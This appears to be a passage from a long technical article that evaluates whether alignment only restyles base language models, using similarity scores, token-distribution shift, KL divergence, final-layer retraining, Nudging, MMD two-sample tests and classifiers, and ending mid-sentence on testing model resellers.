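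The printed answers about entropy show the same thing happening to an idea. Llama 2 Chat illustrated its answer with a machine that burns fuel, and wrongly stated that the fuel's entropy decreases. Without a hint, the base model chose other illustrations, such as water freezing into ice or a pendulum in a clock tower. With the hint, it wrote about a machine in which the fuel's entropy decreases. The researchers don't print the summary for this question, but the base model is very unlikely to have come up with the same odd example independently.

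On average, hints made each base model's responses more similar to those of its own teacher, but not to those of the other aligned model. With examples from Llama 2 Chat, the Llama 2 base model's average similarity to Mistral Instruct was 0.19 to 0.20 on ConflictingQA and 0.22 to 0.23 on LIMA-OE. With hints, it was 0.18 and 0.22. The Mistral base model's similarity to Llama 2 Chat was also no higher with hints than its best score with examples. If hints made a base model behave more like aligned models in general, these scores should have risen too, so the extra similarity is specific to the answer in the hint.

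The experiment lacks a control that separates the base model's contribution from the summary's. Lake and colleagues could have given Llama 2 Chat's summaries to an unrelated model, such as the Mistral base model, which they were already running. If that model also averaged about 0.28 on LIMA-OE, then any competent model given the summary could produce the match, and the score would be weak evidence about the relation between Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat. If it scored clearly lower, the claim would be much stronger.

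Two other controls would help. The researchers could score the summary with no model involved, to find how much overlap comes from the summary alone. They could also give the summary to Llama 2 Chat and have it write the answer again. Since the base model gets a hint, a teacher that also gets one is a fairer reference level than a teacher that doesn't, and its score would presumably be higher than 0.34.

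The hinted result is still informative. Three examples and a summary were enough to get the Llama 2 base model to turn two or three sentences into a long, organized answer in the teacher's style, which it doesn't do unprompted. But the scores without hints are the better guide to what the base model would say by itself. Those scores averaged at most 0.23 on ConflictingQA and 0.25 on LIMA-OE, about two thirds and three quarters of the teacher's self-similarity.

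### What counting words misses

The Jaccard similarity of a response with $m$ distinct stems and a longer one with $n$ cannot exceed $m/n$, so two responses of very different lengths get a low score even if the longer one contains every stem in the shorter one. For example, if a response has 50 distinct stems and all of them appear in a response with 200, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. Two responses with 100 distinct stems each that share only half of them score higher, at 50/150 = 0.33, even though each has 50 stems that the other lacks.

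This matters for the comparison between different aligned models. On ConflictingQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses were less than a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's, and Mistral Instruct's were less than half as long. The responses must have differed less in distinct stems than in length, because longer texts repeat more of their words, but the difference in stems probably explains much of why these models scored only 0.18 and 0.21. LIMA-OE is the fairer test because both models' responses were about two thirds as long as Llama 2 Chat's.

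The hinted base model may also look less similar than it is because its responses were about a quarter shorter than the teacher's. Suppose two Llama 2 Chat responses to a LIMA-OE question have 100 stems each and 51 in common, for a score of 0.34. If one of them lost a quarter of its stems at random, it would keep 75, of which about 38 would still be shared. The score would fall to 38/137, or 0.28, which is the hinted base model's average on LIMA-OE. The same calculation for ConflictingQA gives 0.30, compared with the base model's score of 0.25. Shorter answers could therefore account for the whole shortfall on LIMA-OE and a little over half of it on ConflictingQA. These are upper limits, because a text that is a quarter shorter usually loses less than a quarter of its distinct words. A reader may also fairly count brevity as a real difference in behavior, especially as GPT-4 rated the base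 model's answers lower for depth.

The measure also ignores word order and negation, which can only make responses look more alike than they are. This affects pairs of teacher responses too, so it would cancel out if the base model contradicted the teacher only as often as the teacher contradicts itself, but nobody has checked whether that is the case. Lake and colleagues sorted responses to ConflictingQA by whether they answered "yes", "no" or "both", but only for Llama 2 Chat and for the base model with no examples or with the human-written ones. They didn't sort the hinted base model's responses, and ConflictingQA is the dataset where two responses could share many words and still reach different verdicts.

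GPT-4's similarity ratings fill a little of this gap. Its instructions were to give a 0 to responses that "give different answers" or have little formatting in common, and the hinted base model averaged 1.40 out of 2 on ConflictingQA. Most of the base model's responses therefore can't have given a different answer, though up to nine of the 30 could have received a 0 if there was one rating per question. Embedding similarity avoids the strict length limit but has other problems.

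### Newer and larger models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repetition of the experiment with models newer or larger than the 7-billion-parameter ones from 2023. Repeating it would again require a base model, hints from its aligned version, and a similarity score between the two.

The numbers may not carry over to other models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured how far instruction tuning shifts the distribution of values that a model expresses. On the study's scale, the shift was 0.18 for Llama 2 7B and 6.03 for Llama 3.1 8B. By this measure, alignment seems to have changed Llama 2 unusually little, which would make its aligned version easy to imitate. The reference level may also have risen. In *The Alignment Tax*, all ten responses from the aligned Qwen3-14B fell into a single group for 28.5% of the questions, while this happened for only two questions out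 of 200 with its base model. When a teacher's responses are this alike, its self-similarity is high, and a base model would have to come very close to the teacher's usual answer to match that level.

Ratings of quality are less discouraging, at least for single questions. Zhao and colleagues tested the human-written URIAL prompt on the base version of GPT-4, which scored 7.96 out of 10 on first questions, compared with 8.96 for the aligned GPT-4. That gap of 1.0 is smaller than the 1.4 for Llama 2 7B. Better examples also helped. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.95 with URIAL's three examples and 7.81 with three more, found by searching for examples that raised the score. The aligned version scored 8.27. Examples that included a follow-up question raised the base model's score on follow-ups from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the aligned model's 7.73. But a base model can earn a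 good rating with an answer very different from the aligned model's, so these results don't show whether the two models' responses are similar.

The closest thing to a newer test is *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026), which had three recent base models complete metaphors on five topics, such as time and doubt, 100 times each. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, 87% of its metaphors for time were about a river, while OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases. A few words in an assistant's voice were enough to produce the kind of narrowing that people usually attribute to alignment.

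Two models can each give a narrow range of answers and still differ from each other. Fortier and colleagues found that the most common metaphor in the base version of Llama 3.1 was not always the most common one in the aligned version. Nature-themed examples in the prompt also shifted the base model toward metaphors of mist, seeds and fog. The study includes no content hints and no score for how close the base model's responses come to the aligned model's.

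A second experiment in the same study bears more directly on the idea that alignment captures what a base model already does without adding to it. The researchers trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 examples from the LIMA data plus 35 metaphors, one of them for each of the five topics. When the added metaphor was the one the model already used most, it appeared in 48% to 92% of responses after training. When it was an implausible one about food, such as time as a sandwich, the model never used it. This fits the hypothesis, but the model did use the sandwich metaphor when the training data contained only five to seven copies of it, and developers align commercial models on far more data.

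## Comparing the probabilities the two models give to each next token

A similarity score for two finished responses depends partly on which tokens were randomly sampled. Researchers with access to both models' next-token distributions can avoid this randomness by giving both models the same text and comparing the probabilities they assign to each next token. Lin and colleagues did this in the study that introduced the URIAL prompt, and found that a Llama 2 base model and its aligned version assign the highest probability to the same token at more than three quarters of positions. They took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the base model never writes its own response in this test, so the shared tokens alone don't show that the two models would give similar responses.

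### Ranking the aligned model's choices

The method measures what Lin and colleagues call token distribution shift. It works as follows:

1. The aligned model answers a question at temperature 0, always taking its most probable token.
2. The base model receives the question and the answer up to some position, and computes its own next-token distribution.
3. The researchers look up where the aligned model's actual next token stands in the base model's ranking.
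4. If the token ranks first, the position is unshifted. If it ranks second or third, the position is marginal, and if it ranks lower, the position is shifted.

The researchers repeat the last three steps at every position in the answer. Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens written by the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal, which leaves 7.8% shifted. They also tested two other pairs of 7B models from 2023: Llama 2 with Vicuna, an assistant that other developers made by instruction-tuning Llama 2, and Mistral 7B with Mistral Instruct. Across all three pairs, they report a shifted share of 5–7% in one passage and 5–8% in another.

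Most of the shifted tokens related to style or caution. They included openings such as "Hello", "Thank" and "Great", words that introduce a list, such as "Here", and words that begin a refusal or a warning, such as "cannot", "sorry" and "However". Words that carried information were mostly unshifted. For example, given a question about the smallest dog breed and the beginning of the aligned model's answer, the base model ranked "Chihuahua" first. Shifts were also rarer later in an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and near the end of an answer the base model gave it a probability close to 1.

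These percentages partly reflect how predictable text is. After "Thank", almost any language model will rank "you" first. Lin and colleagues don't report how often an unrelated base model ranks Llama 2 Chat's tokens first, which would be a useful baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 77.7% comes from the two models' shared origin and how much from the predictability of English.

Ranks also don't show differences in probability. Suppose the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.3 and the aligned model gives the same token 0.99. The position counts as unshifted, but the base model, sampled at temperature 1, would choose a different token there 70% of the time.

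### KL divergence, for one token and for a whole response

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities themselves. For two next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is the average, over tokens drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how much more probable $P$ makes the token than $Q$ does. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

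Because a response's probability is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and KL divergence adds up along the response:

$$D\big(P(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P} \sum_{t} D\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The left side is the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses to the prompt $x$. For the right side, a researcher draws responses $y$ from the first model, computes the divergence at each token given the text before it ($y_{<t}$), adds up these divergences within each response, and averages the totals over responses.

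In the toy example, the prompt is "How do I keep bread fresh?" The aligned model gives "Keep it in a paper bag" a probability of 0.8 and "Keep it in the freezer" a probability of 0.2. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and otherwise generates a question about cheese. Each word counts as one token.

- **First word.** The aligned model always writes "Keep", while the base model does so with probability 0.4. The divergence is ln(1/0.4), or 0.916.
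- **Fourth word.** After "Keep it in", the aligned model writes "a" with probability 0.8 and "the" with probability 0.2. The base model's probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so the divergence is only 0.007.
- **Other words.** Both models are certain of them, so they add nothing.

The total is 0.923, which is also what the formula gives for the whole responses: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1). Nearly all of the divergence comes from the first word. Ranks make the two models look much more similar. In "Keep it in a paper bag", five of the six words are unshifted and the first is marginal, because "Keep" is the base model's second choice. No word is shifted, yet the base model fails to answer the question 60% of the time and never answers it at temperature 0.

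Small divergences per token add up in long responses. An average of 0.01 per token comes to 3 over 300 tokens, so a typical response from the first model is about $e^3$, or 20, times as probable under that model as under the second.

KL divergence also has limitations. It depends on direction. The divergence from the toy base model to the aligned one is infinite because the aligned model never asks about cheese. KL divergence also ignores meaning. If another model always wrote "Store it" where the aligned model writes "Keep it", the divergence from the aligned model to that model would be infinite, although a reader would hardly notice the difference. A high total therefore shows that two distributions differ, but they may differ only in wording.

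### What retraining the final layer can change

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, used KL divergence to estimate how much of alignment is restyling. Most of a language model's layers turn the text so far into a vector, and a final layer turns that vector into a score for each token. The researchers froze all but the final layer of Llama 2 base models and trained that layer to minimize the KL divergence from Llama 2 Chat, summed over tokens. Retraining the final layer can make some tokens more probable and others less, but it can't change how the rest of the network processes the text. The researchers call what this layer learns "superficial knowledge".

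Over 100 test responses, the original divergence was greatest in about the first ten tokens, where the new final layer brought it close to zero. Later in the responses, the layer reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it. This fits the finding that shifts are concentrated at the start, but suggests that the smaller, later differences are harder to remove.

Those remaining differences affected some tasks more than others. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the 7B base model solved 3.7%, the version with the new final layer 14.0%, and Llama 2 Chat 23.0%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the same three models gave true and informative answers to 34%, 66% and 68% of questions. At 13B, the version with the new final layer scored clearly below Llama 2 Chat on both tests, with 22.6% against 32.4% on GSM8K and 55% against 71% on TruthfulQA.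 Averaged over the two sizes, the new final layer recovered 58% of the gain from alignment in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness.

One of the mathematics problems was to find the total cost of some pastries. The model with the new final layer set out its answer in steps, as Llama 2 Chat does, and got all three subtotals right, but then wrote "$204 + $160 + $330 = $894" instead of $694. When the researchers gave the original base model Llama 2 Chat's correct answer up to the first digit of the total, it also ranked 8 first. If it ranked 6 second, the ranking method would class this position as marginal, even though this digit determines whether the answer is right.

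"Superficial" here describes where in the network a change can happen, and such a change can have serious consequences. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 7B base model scored 0.66 for harmful responses while Llama 2 Chat scored 0. The new final layer alone lowered the base model's score to 0. This study therefore supports the superficial alignment hypothesis for refusals and for the layout of an answer, but counts against it for arithmetic. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly accepts that much of the gap between base and aligned models lies in stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning abilities may be less superficial.

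### Training on examples and training on rewards

How many tokens shift depends heavily on the type of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. In GRPO, a common form, the model writes several answers to each question, and training rewards those that score above the group's average.

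*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained models in both ways on reasoning problems and applied the ranking method. The table shows its results alongside those for Llama 2.

| Further training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 Chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning problems | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning problems | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

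The last two rows measure the effect of an extra round of training, not the difference between a base model and an aligned one. Zhang and colleagues call their three starting models "base", but all three had already gone through instruction tuning. Supervised fine-tuning also used a learning rate five times as high as GRPO and ran for about 1,500 steps, compared with 190 for GRPO, so some of the contrast between the two methods may come from these settings.

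In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team did start from a base model, and found a similar pattern. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained using rewards for answers a program can check. They measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence but is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions with SimpleRL, a cautious training recipe, and at more than 83% with DAPO, which allows larger changes. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions.

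A model's behavior can change noticeably even when its next-token probabilities shift only slightly. In one of Zhang and colleagues' GRPO runs, the KL divergence from the starting model stayed below 0.004, yet responses became more than 50% longer and accuracy on held-out problems of the kind used in training rose from 41.2% to 51.0%. If the KL divergence is an average per token, as is usual for such training, it adds up to at most 5.3 over a response of 1,330 tokens, the average length at the end of the run. A typical response could then be up to about 200 times as probable under the trained model as under the original.

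### Why similar tokens need not add up to similar responses

In all these measurements, the model from before the training predicts each token from the later model's text so far. If it would have chosen a different token, that choice doesn't affect its later predictions, as it would if the model were writing by itself and had to continue from its own words.

If every position in a 300-token answer has the same independent chance of being shifted, the 5.5% rate for supervised fine-tuning gives 16.5 shifted positions on average. The probability that none are shifted is $0.945^{300}$, or about 1 in 23 million. GRPO's rate of 0.2% gives 0.6 shifted positions on average, and the probability of none is $0.998^{300}$, or 55%.

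Even an answer with no shifted positions may differ from what the original model would write. At temperature 0, the original model departs from the trained model's answer at the first token that is not its own first choice, so marginal positions count as well. Under the same assumption, if 95.1% of positions are unshifted, the probability of no departure in 300 tokens is $0.951^{300}$, or about 1 in 3.5 million. The first departure comes at around the 20th token on average, or around the fifth if 78.9% of positions are unshifted.

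Real shifts cluster at the start of an answer and probably in certain kinds of answer, so they are not independent. This leaves the averages of 16.5 and 0.6 unchanged, but it makes answers with no shifts more common than the calculation implies. It also means that when an answer does have shifts, the first is likely to come early, before most of the answer is written.

The calculation also measures differences in exact wording, many of which are harmless. A model that begins "The total cost is" instead of "To find the total cost" may reach the same answer. Two responses sampled from the same aligned model also soon differ in wording, yet such pairs are the usual reference for similarity. To know whether a difference matters, a researcher has to let the base model continue from its own words and examine the response it produces.

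A single token can determine the whole response. Suppose an aligned model refuses a dangerous request in 100 tokens, beginning with "Sorry", and the base model would have started to comply. Given "Sorry", the base model may rank each of the 99 remaining tokens first, because a refusal is the natural continuation. The ranking method would then give 99% agreement, even though one model refuses and the other complies. A summary that weights every token equally can't distinguish this case from one where the models differ only in a greeting.

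High agreement is better interpreted as a result about prompting, because a base model given the beginning of an aligned answer tends to continue it much as the aligned model would. In tasks that involve writing in another language, *Prefix Text as a Yarn* (2024) found that adding a single token to the prompt made the choices of a base model and its fine-tuned version largely agree. This helps explain why a good prompt can make a base model write like an assistant. However, the token-by-token test helps the base model even more than a content hint does, because a hint summarizes the teacher's answer, while the test provides the answer itself up to the token being predicted.

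### When the base model writes most of the response

A harder test is to let the base model write and step in only where the two models are likely to differ. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, found that the base model's uncertainty predicts where this happens. When they compared Llama 2 70B with its chat version on GSM8K, the two models disagreed more than 90% of the time at positions where the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1. Positions where that probability was below 0.5 made up only 11% of all positions but included over 80% of the shifted ones.

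The Nudging method has the base model write until the probability of its top token falls below a cutoff of 0.3 or 0.4. A much smaller aligned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The small model also determines when the response ends. In one example, Llama 2 70B alone gave a wrong answer to a subtraction problem without showing any working. When a small chat model supplied "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the 70B model worked through the problem and got it right.

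The small model supplied only about 10% of the text but greatly improved the large model's scores. Llama 2 70B averaged 33.8 across 11 benchmarks on its own and 57.9 with words from the 7B chat model. The 7B chat model alone averaged 42.5, and the aligned 70B model averaged 56.7. For Google's Gemma 2 27B, the average rose from 12.4 to 70.3, compared with 74.4 for its aligned version.

These results are good evidence that a base model can replace an aligned one for most tokens, but they also show that the other 10% matter a lot. The nudged Llama 2 model and the aligned one had nearly equal average scores, but they often gave different answers. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the nudged model scored 57.4 and the aligned one 38.3, because the aligned model often replied that the chance was 50%.

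Assistants also seem to share some of the words that a base model lacks. On a broad set of instructions, the large Llama 2 chat model's choice at shifted positions was among the small chat model's top three 70% of the time. Nudging also worked between models from different companies. With words from Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 2 27B did better than Llama 2 70B Chat on various tasks. Like the word-overlap scores, these results suggest that making a base model act like *an* assistant is easier than making it act like its own aligned version.

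*Sparse but Critical* provides the most direct test of whether rare differences matter. It had one model write the response, but took a token from the other wherever the divergence between the two exceeded a threshold. It ran this test with each model as the writer, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students.

| Model writing the response | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
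|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL model | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO model | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Taking about 4% of tokens from the SimpleRL model tripled the base model's accuracy, and taking a similar share from the base model erased SimpleRL's entire gain. The researchers describe the models as similar apart from a few critical decisions, and they conclude that the base model could already produce the better lines of reasoning. The experiment supports this, since the base model wrote over 90% of the tokens in the successful responses. It also shows that two models can agree at 98% of positions and still differ threefold in how often they solve a problem.

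Neither ranks nor uncertainty would have reliably identified these decisions. At positions with high divergence, the trained model's top token was the base model's first choice about 30% of the time, and it was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. The ranking method would therefore class most of these positions as unshifted or marginal. DAPO also changed some predictions that the base model had been confident about, which a cutoff like the one in Nudging would miss. A human reader would not do much better, because most of the base model's tokens that derailed the trained models looked reasonable in context.

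## Statistical tests and classifiers that try to tell two models apart

Two sets of sampled responses can differ because the models differ or because of chance in sampling. A two-sample test helps separate these explanations by measuring how unlikely a difference this large would be if both sets came from the same distribution. For language models, it tests whether the two are alike in the strictest sense, which is that both give every possible response the same probability. Lake and colleagues did not run such a test on their base and aligned models, but their published averages are enough to estimate the distance used in one common test. That distance includes something their own comparison leaves out.

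### How a two-sample test works

The null hypothesis is that both sets of responses come from the same distribution. The researcher chooses a number that measures how different the sets are, then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is below a threshold, often 0.05, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis.

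A false alarm occurs when the test concludes that two distributions differ although they are the same. With a significance threshold of 0.05, this happens at most 5% of the time when the distributions are the same. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference when there is one. Power rises with the number of responses and the size of the difference, and depends on how the researcher measures difference.

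The permutation procedure is a simple way to get the p-value. The researcher pools all the responses, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the difference again. They repeat this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the original one. This works because, if both models have the same distribution, swapping the model labels on responses makes no difference. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that this interchangeability gives the test exactly the false-alarm rate the researcher chose.

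A test can miss a large difference between two models when it has few responses. Suppose we ask the toy models from earlier how to keep bread fresh. The aligned model answers "paper bag" three times and "freezer" once, while the base model asks about cheese three times and answers "paper bag" once. There are 70 ways to split these eight responses into two groups of four. In 10 of them, the groups differ at least as much as the models' actual responses do, so the p-value is 10/70, or 0.14, and the test finds no significant difference. Yet the models are very different, since the base model fails to answer 60% of the time. With twice as many responses in the same proportions, the p-value is 0.014 and the test finds a significant difference.

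### Maximum mean discrepancy

The measure of difference in that example was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $y$ and $y'$ be two independent responses from model $P$, $z$ and $z'$ two independent responses from model $Q$, and $k$ a similarity score. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, z)].$$

The squared distance is the first model's self-similarity plus the second's, minus twice their cross-similarity. When there are many prompts, the researcher computes this distance for each prompt and averages the results, so that each answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt.

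If each response is a point in space, the formula gives the squared distance between the center of one model's points and the center of the other's. This value cannot be negative as long as $k$ belongs to a class of functions called kernels, which includes Jaccard similarity and exact matching. When the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero.

For the toy models, with exact matching, the aligned model's self-similarity is 0.68, the base model's is 0.46 and the cross-similarity is 0.26. The squared MMD is 0.68 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.62. The other toy base model always answers "paper bag", so its self-similarity is 1 and its cross-similarity with the aligned model is 0.80. Its squared MMD is 0.68 + 1 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.08, which is above zero because this model never answers "freezer".

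Lake and colleagues report self-similarity for both the base model and the teacher, but of the two, they used only the teacher's to judge how close the imitation came.

### The imitation study's results as distances

The table below applies the formula to the average Jaccard similarities that Lake and colleagues published for LIMA-OE, their set of 50 open-ended questions. They did not calculate these distances themselves. The teacher is Llama 2 Chat, which has a self-similarity of 0.34.

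| Compared with Llama 2 Chat | Own self-similarity | Cross-similarity | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, no examples | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 base, human-written examples | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 base, teacher's answers to the same example questions | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 base, content hints | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
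| *A model with the same distribution* | *0.34* | *0.34* | *0* |

Prompting the base model with examples of the teacher's answers reduces its distance from the teacher by about half, and prompting it with content hints reduces the distance by about 70%. With hints, the base model is closer to Llama 2 Chat than either of the other aligned models is.

The distances also rank the models differently from the cross-similarities. GPT-3.5 Turbo shares more words with Llama 2 Chat than the base model with human-written examples does (0.26 against 0.20), but both are equally far from Llama 2 Chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses resemble each other more than the base model's do, so their limited overlap with Llama 2 Chat's reflects a consistent difference. The base model's responses vary more, which accounts for some of their low overlap.

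This correction can also make a model with highly varied responses seem closer to the teacher than it is. A model whose responses share no words with the teacher's or with each other would have a squared distance of 0.34, while a model that wrote the same unrelated text every time would have a squared distance of 1.34. Both would be useless as imitations, so the distance needs to be read alongside the cross-similarity.

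The published averages have only two decimals, which alone could change any of these distances by up to 0.02. Sampling adds more error. The study measured the cross-similarity of Llama 2 Chat and Mistral Instruct twice, using a response from each in turn as the reference, and got 0.26 and 0.25. The distance between the two models is therefore 0.11 or 0.13, depending on which figure goes into the formula. The gap between 0.08 and 0.11 in the table is too small to support a strong conclusion.

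Mistral with hints was the only case where the cross-similarity (0.31) exceeded the teacher's self-similarity (0.29). The distance is still positive, at 0.29 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.05, because the base model's responses vary less than the teacher's.

The distances for hinted models have a more serious problem than rounding. The formula assumes that the two models' responses are independent, but a hinted base model has read a summary of the teacher's response, so its own response depends on it. If a hint led the base model to copy the teacher's response word for word all five times, its self-similarity and cross-similarity would both be 1, and the formula would give 0.34 + 1 − 2 = −0.66, which is impossible for a squared distance. Real hints have a much weaker effect but probably push the result in the same direction, so 0.08 and 0.05 are more likely too low than too high. A proper test would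 use a new hint for each hinted response and compare these responses with fresh ones from the teacher. The 0.13 for the base model with the teacher's examples is more reliable, because those examples answer other questions.

A test with enough data would almost certainly reject the hypothesis that the hinted Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat have the same distribution. If they did, the three averages on ConflictingQA's 434 questions should be equal, but they are 0.36 for Llama 2 Chat, 0.26 for the hinted Llama 2 and 0.25 between the two. A test on word counts alone could probably tell the models apart, because the hinted Llama 2 gives shorter answers.

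### Checking whether a company serves the model it advertises

Tests based on MMD can detect much smaller changes than the step from a base model to an aligned one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents one for customers who pay a company to run an open model such as Meta's Llama. The company may have changed the model, for instance by quantizing it (storing its weights at lower precision) to save money. A customer can sample responses from the service and from the original model, then test whether both sets come from the same distribution.

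Their preferred similarity score is the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. It is crude because an added word shifts every word after it, so "Keep it in a paper bag" and "Just keep it in a paper bag" match at no position. The kernel also treats each position separately, so it misses some differences between models. If one model writes "red apple" and "green pear" half the time each, and another writes "red pear" and "green apple" half the time each, the measured distance between them is zero.

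Exact matching would eventually reveal any difference, but long responses hardly ever repeat word for word, so a small sample gives it almost nothing to count. The Hamming kernel does better because partial matches are common. Gao and colleagues tested it on 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the models continued for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten responses per fragment from each model, the test's median power was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of the original. (A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that lets a company recognize its own text.)

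Results varied widely around the median. The test detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B every time but an 8-bit version only 8% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate of 5%. A failure to reject in the second case would be very weak evidence that the model was unchanged.

Swapping in a different model was much easier to detect. Among 13 aligned models, the test told every pair apart 100% of the time, except pairs within the Llama family. For example, it distinguished the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 75% of the time. The test could also detect a small amount of extra training. After one pass through 1,000 training examples, or 42 small updates, it distinguished Llama 3 8B from the original more than half the time, even when the training examples were code and the test used Wikipedia. Developers change a base model far more than this when they align it.

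Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them failed. Some were far from the original, and one company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. Several pairs were far apart but had similar accuracy, often because both did badly and made different mistakes.

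### Classifiers that name the model

Another test is to train a classifier to predict which model wrote a response. If the models have the same distribution of responses, no classifier can beat chance. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of several models, trained a classifier on 10,000 from each model and tested it on the rest. When the choice was between GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, the classifier identified the right model from a single response 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

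With two models, the classifier's accuracy also limits how much the distributions can overlap. In the bread example, the best classifier guesses "base model" for the question about cheese and "aligned model" for everything else. It is right for all of the aligned model's responses and 60% of the base model's, or 80% overall. The overlap is the probability the two distributions have in common, which is 0.3 for "paper bag" plus 0.1 for "freezer", or twice the 20% error rate. An imperfect classifier makes more errors than the best possible one, so twice its error rate is an upper limit on the overlap.

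Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from its aligned version, and it was right 96.8% of the time. The two distributions therefore overlap by at most about 6%. Some of the difference may come from the task, since elsewhere in the study the base models continued web pages while the aligned models answered chat prompts. The researchers weren't trying to make the base model imitate an assistant, so the result corresponds to the first row of the table above, not the rows with examples or hints.

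The classifier had much more trouble telling apart aligned Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. It distinguished the 14B model from the 32B model only 63.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Alignment seems to change a model's text much more recognizably than doubling its size does.

This kind of identification can work even when similarity scores are high. Responses from different chat models to the same prompt had an average ROUGE-1 score (another measure of shared words) of 0.50, compared with 0.66 for two responses from the same model. The classifier was almost always right even though the similarity between models was about three quarters of the self-similarity. On LIMA-OE, the hinted Llama 2 reached 82% of its teacher's self-similarity. The two measures are on different scales, but a classifier could still succeed at a figure like 82%.

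Word choice accounted for much of the classifier's accuracy. Shuffling the words in each response hardly lowered accuracy, and the first token alone was enough for about 50%. Asking four aligned models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Content also helped, since the classifier still identified the right source more than 90% of the time after another model had paraphrased or translated the responses.

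Classifiers and MMD tests can disagree because a classifier may judge each response on its own, while an MMD test compares sets of responses. When Sun and colleagues sampled one model at five temperatures from 0 to 1, their classifier identified the temperature only 37.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Gao and colleagues, using MMD tests, found temperature differences quite easy to detect. Temperature mainly affects how much a model's responses vary, which is much easier to see in several hundred responses than in one. A classifier that reads one response at a time could therefore miss the loss of variety that alignment causes.

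Both methods can also detect unimportant differences. If a copy of a chatbot gave the same advice as the original but ended every answer with "I hope this helps!", a classifier would tell the two apart perfectly. Something similar happens in practice when a company changes a model's settings.

### When a model fails to match itself

A model's distribution over responses depends on its temperature and hidden instructions as well as its weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much this matters. It introduces a test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The researchers ask the relay's model five questions that each require picking from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors. They ask each question 50 times and compare how often the model picks each option with the frequencies in a stored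 record of 1,000 answers from the genuine model.

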